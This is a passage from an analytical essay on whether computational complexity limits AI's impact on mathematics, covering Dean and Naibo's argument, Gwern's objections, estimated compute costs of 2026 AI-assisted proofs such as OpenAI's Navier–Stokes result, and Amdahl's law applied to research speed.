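3. If a problem has high complexity, deciding arbitrary cases of it is inherently difficult with any computer we can build and use.

They conclude that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of one of the central goals of mathematics.

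They call a statement an open question if nobody has yet proved or refuted it. They fix a list of axioms and a set of logical rules, and define PROV as the set of all statements that follow from the axioms under those rules. Goldbach's conjecture is one case of the problem "is this statement in PROV?", much as 91 is one case of "is this number prime?". Complexity theory applies to the problem because it has infinitely many cases.

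G. H. Hardy wrote in 1929 that if a mechanical method could decide which statements are provable, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such method exists.

### How hard it is to decide what is provable

| Statements about | Deciding which are provable |
|---|---|
| Sets, or whole numbers with addition and multiplication | No algorithm can do it |
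| Whole numbers with addition only | At least 2^(2^(cn)) steps in the worst case |
| Real numbers, including Euclidean geometry | At least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case |
| "And", "or" and "not" only | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |

A program can eventually confirm any theorem of set theory by checking all possible proofs in order, but no program can recognise every statement that has no proof.

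In 1974 Michael Rabin, who had proved the lower bound for addition with Michael Fischer, applied such results to AI. He suggested that even short statements would "very often, perhaps even almost always" have no proof of practical length. The theorems show that infinitely many statements have no proof of practical length, but Rabin was guessing when he said "almost always".

Dean and Naibo also consider whether AI could escape these limits by working in parallel. A machine that kept doubling its number of processors could solve exponential problems quickly, but real hardware has a fixed number. Ten thousand agents, as in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, can do at most 10,000 times as much as one agent in the same time, which is enough to add 13 variables to an exhaustive search.

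### Whether mathematicians choose the hard cases

The theorems make the second premise secure. The argument is weaker where it moves from arbitrary statements to the ones mathematicians choose, because a problem that is hard in general can be easy in particular kinds of cases. For example, 3-SAT is NP-complete, but 2-SAT, in which each clause has at most two variables, is easy. The clause "not x or y" means that if x is true, so is y, and a program can quickly follow chains of these implications. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true forces it to be false and assuming it is false forces it to be true.

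Large formulas from practical problems can be easy to solve too. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a planning program that solved a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without undoing a single guess.

Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously. They call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements mathematicians are likely to formulate or find important, but they knew of no systematic attempt to develop one.

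Mathematicians' choice of questions could bias the sample either way. They tend to ask questions that connect to what they already know, which should make those questions easier than average. But a question usually becomes famous after many people have failed to answer it, so a list like the Millennium Prize Problems leaves out the easy ones. The undecidability theorem doesn't show which bias is larger. Its proof uses statements that encode the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and nobody has shown that the famous open questions are of this kind.

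Even if the chosen questions are hard, AI might still answer them much faster than people do. Dean and Naibo restated their argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a guest post on the newsletter Silicon Reckoner. A logician replied in the comments that inherent complexity does limit AI, but that AI could still change mathematics by finding proofs substantially faster. This objection seems right, because provability was just as undecidable in 1600 as now, yet algebraic notation, calculus and computers have made mathematicians far more productive since then.

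### Whether proofs are the goal

Some mathematicians and philosophers would also dispute how much finding proofs matters. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) writes that mathematics aims at more than making true statements and that we ultimately look to it for understanding. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue.

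This doesn't refute the first premise, which is only that finding proofs is a central goal. If Avigad and Collas are right, a limit on finding proofs and a large increase in the number of proofs both matter less.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematicians can have a proof without yet understanding it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao as saying that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams adds that the proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

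That proof also reversed the usual order of work. Dean and Naibo had defended modelling mathematics with formal proofs by noting that finding an informal argument is normally the hard part, and formalising it afterwards is mostly routine. Alpöge and Claude released the formal proof first, and mathematicians now have to extract from it an argument that people can follow.

### Whether AI methods are brute force

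Dean and Naibo also claim that the AI methods used so far are forms of brute force and can therefore decide only statements of low logical complexity. They use "brute force" to mean generating candidates and testing them. The searches they describe go through more candidates than a person could survey and rely on general-purpose rules instead of facts about the problem.

One of their examples is the Robbins problem from the 1930s, which asks whether three equations about "or" and "not" imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Steve Winker had shown that the answer is yes if the equations imply that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found two such expressions and a 13-line proof. The successful run took eight days and about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite expressions.

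Another example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs. FunSearch looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 that contain no three evenly spaced points (counting 0 as the number after 2). In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. This took about 2.5 million rounds, while an exhaustive search would have had to check more than 10^1975 sets of points.

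FunSearch's search was therefore far from exhaustive. If generating and testing a tiny fraction of the candidates counts as brute force, so does much of mathematicians' work when they try one idea after another. Calling a method brute force in this broad sense doesn't establish how much computation it needs or what it can't do.

Some results from 2026 also don't fit the description. Dean and Naibo contrast brute force with the use of concepts from apparently unrelated subjects. An OpenAI model used such concepts to refute Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

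The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture is closer to their pattern, because it consists of one finite object, a three-dimensional map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof checker Isabelle on the day Alpöge announced it, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. But Tao, quoted in *Brute intelligence*, thought the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

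### The logical complexity of the problems AI solved

Logicians classify statements about whole numbers by the layers of "there is" and "for every" in front of a condition that a computer can check in finite time. The table uses each statement's most natural form, because a proved statement is trivially equivalent to any other proved statement, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

| Level | Form | Open question | Result found with AI in 2026 |
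|---|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | A finite check | Is R(5,5) equal to 43? | R(8,10) is at least 345 |
| Σ1 | Some n passes a check | Does the machine Antihydra stop? | The Jacobian conjecture has a counterexample |
| Π1 | Every n passes a check | Goldbach's conjecture | The Riemann hypothesis |
| Π2 | For every n, some m passes a check | P ≠ NP | VP ≠ VNP |
| Π3 | For every n, there is an m such that every k passes a check | Does Rule 30's centre column have equally many 0s and 1s in the long run? | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false |

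The Riemann hypothesis is about complex numbers, but Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement about whole numbers. For a positive whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × ln H. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32.

Erdős's unit distance conjecture was about a rate of growth, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. The result that refutes it has three layers: there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for every N, there is a set of n > N points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. The Navier–Stokes result concerns continuous flows, so its usual statement doesn't fit this classification.

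Dean and Naibo wrote in their summary that, as far as they knew, automated methods had not resolved any significant open question at level Π1 or above. That no longer describes what AI can do well, even though the proof from Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis wasn't fully automatic. Dean and Naibo weren't alone in expecting a longer wait. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

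The summary allows for a partial success that turns out to resemble the earlier brute-force cases. Like those cases, the Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to survey, but it relies on a great deal of specialised number theory and proves a Π1 statement. Dean and Naibo don't appear to have published a reply to the 2026 results.

A deeper problem with Dean and Naibo's claim about logical complexity is that proving one statement is different from deciding every statement in a class. Testing numbers one at a time can't prove a Π1 statement. But a proof is a finite object, so "this statement has a proof" is Σ1 whatever the level of the statement, and a search through all proofs will eventually find one if one exists. Dean and Naibo acknowledged this, and wrote that nothing in principle ruled out a computer solving a Millennium-style problem this way the next day.

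One reason to expect searches for proofs to be difficult is that a proof by induction may require a different claim from the one we want to prove. Proofs about all whole numbers often use induction, which shows that a claim holds for 1 and that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. Suppose we want to show that the first n odd numbers always add up to a perfect square. Knowing only that the sum so far is some square doesn't help with the next step. If we claim instead that the sum is n^2, we can add the next odd number, 2n + 1, and get n^2 + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)^2. No algorithm can put a general limit on how complicated the required claim might be.

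Low logical complexity doesn't make a statement easy to prove. Whether the Ramsey number R(5,5) is 43 is a question at the lowest level of complexity because a finite check would settle it, but nobody can carry out that check. Fermat's Last Theorem is Π1 and took more than 350 years to prove. The statement that for every n there is a prime larger than n is Π2, one level higher, yet Euclid proved it in a few lines.

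### Gwern's objections and which of them apply to mathematics

*Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes the broader argument that complexity theory will prevent AI from having much effect on the world. According to this argument, most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best AI can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Solving them would therefore bring only slightly greater rewards and change little in the long run. Gwern thinks each step is questionable or false.

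His point about relative advantage applies to mathematics. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two reasoners can face the same exponential limit while one works a million times faster. In an exhaustive search, that speed lets the faster one handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. It helps far more in tasks such as trying known methods on thousands of open problems, where the work grows in proportion to the number of problems.

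Approximation helps much less with proofs. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities whose length is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is good enough for practical purposes. But a proof with one false step may prove nothing. It can still be valuable if someone can repair it, as Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor did with Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Gwern also recommends randomised algorithms, which can be wrong but are often faster. After 40 rounds, a standard randomised test has a chance below one in 10^24 of accepting a composite number as prime. This is good enough for encryption, but mathematicians don't count passing the test as a proof.

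However, they can prove an approximation of the statement they want. Tao's theorem about almost all Collatz orbits and the bound R(5,5) ≤ 46 both have complete proofs, although the results establish less than people hoped.

Gwern also suggests changing the problem. A warehouse can paint lines on the floor for its robots instead of waiting for robots that see as well as people. Mathematicians have even more freedom, because they can replace a question with a special case or work on something else. An AI could therefore greatly increase the number of new theorems by working where short proofs exist, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether P equals NP.

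Gwern's main example from games, Go, applies only partly to finding proofs, because a Go program only has to beat its opponent, whereas a proof has to be correct. Gwern uses the example to answer the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had argued that people who work on computationally hard problems need never worry about running out of work, because some mathematical problems will always challenge computers. Gwern replies that Go is hard in the same sense and AI already plays it better than any human.

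He also argues that small advantages can have large effects. He calculates from their chess ratings that the 2016 program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of individual games but 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also add up over the steps of a proof, even though mathematics has no opponent to beat. If a system can't correct its mistakes, raising its chance of getting each step right from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it about 8,500 times as likely to produce a correct 1,000-step proof.

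## The computation spent on each AI result

AI companies have published enough about some of their 2026 results to estimate how much computation each one took. The most detailed account is of the largest known run, OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. The Millennium Prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A proof of any one of four statements would settle the official problem. In statements A and B, no singularity forms when no outside force acts. In C and D, one can form under a smooth force.

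OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of statements C and D in the official problem description, which say that smooth solutions can break down when a smooth force acts on the fluid. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and the force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster, while the total energy stays finite. The difficult part was making the large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

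OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September. It also set them easier problems, including whether singularities can form under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that singularities can form, even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Its coding agent Codex collected the most useful ideas from each group for use in later prompts. The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agent started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

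The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried.

If 10,000 agents wrote all 130 billion tokens, each wrote an average of 13 million, or about 41 a second for 88 hours. Each agent sent a message roughly every 20 minutes, or once every 48,000 tokens, so most of the writing was probably reasoning and code rather than conversation.

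Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would add up to about 100 years of continuous work. This is an upper estimate, because many agents joined only after the Euler proof. If the Euler group started at the same time as everyone else, about 38 hours remained after its proof, and 10,000 agents would have done 43 years of work in that time.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, $50 per million tokens, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million. The true cost could be higher, since OpenAI used a more capable unreleased model and the calculation leaves out the tokens the agents read. It could also be lower, since OpenAI doesn't pay its own list price.

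Other estimates of the cost vary widely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts it at several million dollars in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates $2.7 million, while a headline in AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* gives more than $40 million. The $40 million figure implies a price of over $300 per million output tokens, six times Astra's list price, and is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's estimate.

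OpenAI gave no separate token count for the Euler proof. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is equivalent to one agent working continuously for about seven months. At the rate calculated above, the hundred agents would have written about 740 million tokens, which would cost $37,000 at the same price.

### Results from a single agent

Few results needed nearly this much computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes many more proofs from the same internal model, which the company released in October. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of these proofs each came from one agent answering one prompt.

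The ten results that OpenAI published in August, including the one on Ramsey numbers with many colours, were also cheap to find. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed for all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, or $200 each on average. The estimate excludes writing the papers and formalising the proofs afterwards.

Binder estimates that solving an open problem took an average of 2.7 × 10^19 operations, or about $110, across nine problems with usable data. The most expensive solution cost 50 times as much as the cheapest. Formalising a solution in Lean cost about $940 on average across 49 problems, so checking the typical proof by machine cost more than finding it. Binder warns that these estimates are highly uncertain because the companies release little data, and inconsistently. If the estimates are roughly right, Navier–Stokes took about 24,000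 times as much computation as the average solution.

AlphaProof's longest runs on olympiad problems used 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 4 × 10^22 operations if each TPU performs 10^15 a second. That is about 1,600 times Binder's average for an open research problem. The true ratio is probably smaller because chips rarely reach their full speed. Even so, a few years of progress in models evidently reduced the computation needed by far more than the extra difficulty of research increased it.

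Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of a smaller run. In August, three months before Alpöge's proof, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the known lower bound on the proportion of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This took 31 million output tokens, which would cost $1,550 at $50 per million.

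Formalising a known proof can be much more expensive. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's argument. The agents produced 13 million lines in 11 days and used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices the tokens at $300,000. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise the theorem, but his project also includes adding foundational number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide to the modern proof, which Anthropic's agents didn't do.

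| Result | Computation reported | Approximate price at $50 per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion output tokens | $6.5 million |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | $37,000, if they wrote at the Navier–Stokes rate |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (formalisation only) | 6 billion output tokens | $300,000 |
| Zeros on the critical line | 31 million output tokens | $1,550 |

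### Results without a published cost

Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used on the Riemann hypothesis, as Grey Enlightenment points out in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). His timeline, as summarised by Mowshowitz, covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October to the proof of the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

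The Fermat project used about 460 output tokens for each line of Lean. At that rate, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would take about 7.8 billion tokens, or $390,000. This rough estimate covers only writing the Lean code, and discovering the proof may have cost much more or much less.

Reports of the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture include how long it took but not how much it cost. The conjecture concerns how many bits of a random input a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, there is a bit that changes the polynomial's value appreciably on average when flipped, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most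 influential bit, substitute its value and repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant. For most inputs, this takes only polynomially more readings than the quantum computer needs.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof during the third day of a run. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. The duration doesn't show how much computation the run used, because the system could have run one instance of the model or thousands. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know how much PSI's system contributed beyond the model itself.

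In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI says that the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came from testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems. The successful answer may have taken little computation, but a full count would include the computation used on the other problems in the collection.

### Why more computation helps

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have a model attempt the same problem many times. If the model has probability p of solving the problem in one attempt, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct, then the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 3,000 give 95%. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, the mathematician Daniel Litt guessed that the models of the time could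 settle some mildly interesting conjectures if given about a million attempts.

Across many problems, the success rate rises much more slowly, because p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, varies so much between them. Suppose p ranges from 1 down to one in a million, with equally many problems in each factor of ten. Ten attempts at each problem then solve about a sixth of the problems, and 100 attempts solve about a third. Solving each further sixth takes ten times as many attempts.

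Measured curves are often even flatter. For example, AlphaProof's success rate on past IMO problems rose by only about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in search.

Results from 2026 also show diminishing returns at high scores. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT 2025 (test)* compares methods on problems from a student competition. Squeeze Evolve scored 92% at 25 cents a problem and 93.1% at 56 cents. RSA scored 93.3% at 94 cents, so the choice of method mattered more than the extra spending on computation.

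Repeated attempts can't help if p is practically zero. After 1,000 failures, we can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.3% for that model and prompt. A better model could still have a much higher p. Epoch AI argues that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks that a model can already solve occasionally. More reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, can also enable it to solve tasks that it couldn't have solved with any amount of inference.

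Letting a model reason for longer can raise p, as it did when h1 worked on Putnam problems, but extra hardware can't easily shorten the time this takes. One agent writing 41 tokens a second would need about 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* summarises an interview in which Noam Brown of OpenAI uses this delay to argue against AI becoming vastly superhuman overnight. He also cites the unit distance problem as evidence that even the public model GPT-5.5 has abilities that appear only with enough computation and suitable supporting software.

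Parallel agents avoid some of the delay if they can share what they find. In the work on zeta zeros, Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. After some encouragement, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The other 30 looked for new ideas and found none that helped, though nobody could have known beforehand which agents would fail.

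Adding agents can also make coordination harder. In Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of how theorems depend on one another. Agents use the map to choose their next task, and a plain-language description of each theorem helps them find and reuse it. The earlier attempts still supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof.

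OpenAI hasn't published a controlled comparison for Navier–Stokes, such as running the same model with 100 agents, or with 10,000 that couldn't communicate, so we can't tell how much the number of agents contributed and how much the Euler proof and the newer version of the model did.

### The same performance for less

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Chicago Booth reports that, for models about as capable as the original GPT-3, the price of a million tokens fell from $60 in late 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024, or about tenfold a year. The best models still cost about $50 per million output tokens in 2026, but they can do far more with each token.

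Better methods also lower the cost. The podcast *How an Open AI System Verified 672 Hard Math Proofs* (2026) describes a Princeton system that produced Lean proofs for a benchmark of 672 Putnam-level problems at a cost of $294, or 44 cents a problem. One run of a comparable open system had reportedly cost about $170,000, or $253 a problem. The Princeton team used a model with freely available weights, so the saving didn't come from buying access to a stronger one.

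The software company Cline reports that a DeepSeek model achieved a gold-medal score on the 2026 IMO for 12 cents. But Cline ran several attempts, took the best score on each problem and counted only the price of the best run. The score therefore cost more than 12 cents, though surely still far less than AlphaProof's two to three days of training on each problem it solved in 2024.

### What a price leaves out

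A price per success usually omits the cost of failures. More than half of the tokens in OpenAI's September effort went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. If we count the whole effort, the two announced results cost $15 million at list price, rather than $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes plus a small amount for Euler.

The distortion can be much larger for cheaper results. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried, or about one in 39. If every attempt had cost $200, each solution would have cost nearly $8,000. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give the number of other problems its model attempted, so the $200 average for its ten solutions may be far below the cost per solution with failed attempts included. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release didn't include his conjecture, and assumed that the company had tried it and failed.

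When a benchmark uses a fixed, public list of problems, developers can't report only their successes. Epoch AI has built one such benchmark from 68 Erdős problems, none of which had a known solution in August 2026.

Earlier human work also reduces the computation needed. Quanta Magazine reports that both OpenAI and the rival team of Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster relied heavily on methods developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. These methods combine infinitely many well-behaved flows, called layers, into one flow with a singularity. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used them on a version of the Euler equations, but adding the layers together made the outside force too irregular for the Millennium problem. The agents had to solve the hard problem of keeping the force smooth, but they didn't have to invent the whole approach.

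Even a rumour can suggest where a large search might succeed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, after almost a year of work with AI models. Willison compares this to computer security, where the rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Knowing that a solution exists makes it much less risky to spend millions of dollars searching for a proof.

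It is less clear whether OpenAI benefited from the content of the other team's work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, although its Euler proof was quite different. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but considered this unlikely. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to Williams.

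These prices also exclude training costs. Binder leaves them out because companies train models mainly for coding and other paid work, so trying one more math problem adds only the cost of inference. This is reasonable for deciding whether to try that problem, but not for pricing the whole advance in AI mathematics. If mathematics accounted for 1% of the value of a model that cost $2 billion to train, its share of the training cost would be $20 million, more than the list price of all the tokens the agents wrote in September.

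None of these prices shows how much computation a theorem requires. The 130 billion tokens include wrong turns and repeated work, and a later model might find the same proof with far fewer. Changing the method can reduce the price of proving the same 672 theorems more than 500-fold, so the original price mostly reflected the method. A high price is therefore weak evidence that a theorem needs a lot of computation, while a low price is more informative because it shows that the theorem needed no more computation than was used, given the model and the mathematics already available.

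## How the computational share limits the speed of mathematics as a whole

Even if AI made mathematical thinking almost instant, the other parts of a project would still take time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and his argument also applies to research.

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 20 weeks of computation that better ideas can't reduce and 80 weeks of thinking. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 20 + 0.8 = 20.8 weeks, so it runs 4.8 times faster. Instant thinking would still leave 20 weeks of computation, so the gain can never exceed 5. In general, if a share f of the work can't be sped up and the rest runs s times faster, the whole project runs

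1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. This formula is Amdahl's law, and f here is the computational share.

| Computational share f | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

Faster hardware raises the limit on the overall gain. If the computation in the example also runs ten times faster, the project takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 weeks and the gain is about 36. Without faster computation, making the thinking 10,000 times faster instead of 100 would only raise the gain from 4.8 to 5.

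The law makes four assumptions, each of which can fail: that everything in a project happens in sequence, that f stays fixed, that mathematicians keep working on the same mix of problems, and that thinking can't replace computation.

### Larger problems and overlapping projects

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), the best-known reply to Amdahl, describes three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories in which 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. Amdahl's law predicts that such programs would run roughly 110 to 200 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors than on one processor. The Sandia team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. It had given the larger machine larger problems, and nearly all the extra work could be divided among the processors.

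The same could happen in mathematics. Suppose mathematicians still spend 20 weeks on computation and 80 on thinking, but the thinking is now 100 times faster. In those 100 weeks they do work that used to take 20 weeks of computation and 8,000 of thinking, a speedup of about 80 times instead of 4.8. But this only works for problems that need much more thought and no more computation. Proving a more general theorem may be one of these, but checking Goldbach's conjecture up to a higher limit takes more computation.

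*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* argues that the two formulas define the sequential share differently. Its example is a run on ten processors that spends 60% of its time on sequential steps. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. A single processor would take 4.6 times as long, so the same sequential steps would take up only 13% of its time. Amdahl's law also gives a speedup of 4.6 when the sequential share is 13%.

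The value of f therefore depends on when it is measured. In the 100-week project, computation takes 20% of the time before AI speeds up the thinking and 96% afterwards. AI mathematicians could thus spend nearly all their time waiting for calculations even if AI had helped considerably.

An AI can start other projects while a calculation runs. In the example, it finishes its thinking on a project in 0.8 weeks. If it starts a new project each time it does so, it will eventually complete one every 0.8 weeks, with about 25 calculations running at once on separate machines. A person who overlapped projects this way would complete one every 80 weeks. Each of the AI's answers still takes 20.8 weeks, but it produces 100 times as many per year as the person. Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon each answer arrives, while the number of answers depends on how many machines someone is willing to pay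 for.

Many single calculations can also be split up. The calculation that showed R(5,5) ≤ 46 took 80 processor-years, which would be about a month on 1,000 processors. But the rounds of a Mersenne test have to run one after another.

Projects can also differ widely from the average f. Suppose nine projects out of ten are pure thinking, one is pure computation, and all take equally long. Then f is 10%, and making thinking 100 times faster speeds up mathematics 9.2 times if mathematicians keep the same mix of projects, or 100 times if they drop the computational one. Faster thinking makes such a shift likely. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said of the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture that AI often gets surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed".

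### When thinking can replace computation

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is 0.5, making one input 1% cheaper relative to the other raises its relative use by about 0.5%. If it is zero, the two are used in fixed proportions.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the scarcest input eventually determines the pace, and growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". If it is above 1, the plentiful input can keep progress accelerating on its own. They consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case, because researchers wouldn't be necessary if it were higher.

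The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out what this implies for a fixed research budget. Let f be the slow part's share of the cost and σ the elasticity. His result means that when σ is below 1, the gain can't exceed (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), however cheap the other part becomes. The table applies his formula to f = 20%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if thinking is 100 times as productive | Ceiling |
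|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 214 |
| 1 | 40 | None |
| 2 | 80 | None |

An elasticity of substitution of zero gives Amdahl's law, but even modest substitution raises the maximum speedup a lot. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields with a median of about 0.5, though they are based on differences between people on research teams, not on machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing.

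Mathematicians have often replaced computation with reasoning. Helfgott's work on the weak Goldbach conjecture left far fewer numbers to check, and one identity removed most of the patterns in the proof that R(5,5) ≤ 46. Projects therefore often use more computation than they need. But reasoning can't reduce computation below a lower bound, such as the one that now applies to multiplying matrices with arithmetic operations.

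The best-studied case is AI research, where economists disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how computing per employee changed at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing. But the estimate fell to about zero when they accounted for experiments growing along with the companies' biggest models.

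The two estimates use the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research used a third as much computing as training for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In more recent reviews, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), and Epoch AI calls it shaky (*The least understood driver of AI progress*).

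AI research is also a poor guide to mathematics because so much of it consists of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Testing an idea for a better AI model may require training a model, whereas testing a proof usually requires only reading it or running Lean.

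Even if AI could do every research task, progress might slow because the easier discoveries would already have been made. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where better fishermen "would not change what is in the pond". If the remaining problems need longer calculations, f will rise over time.

### How large the share is

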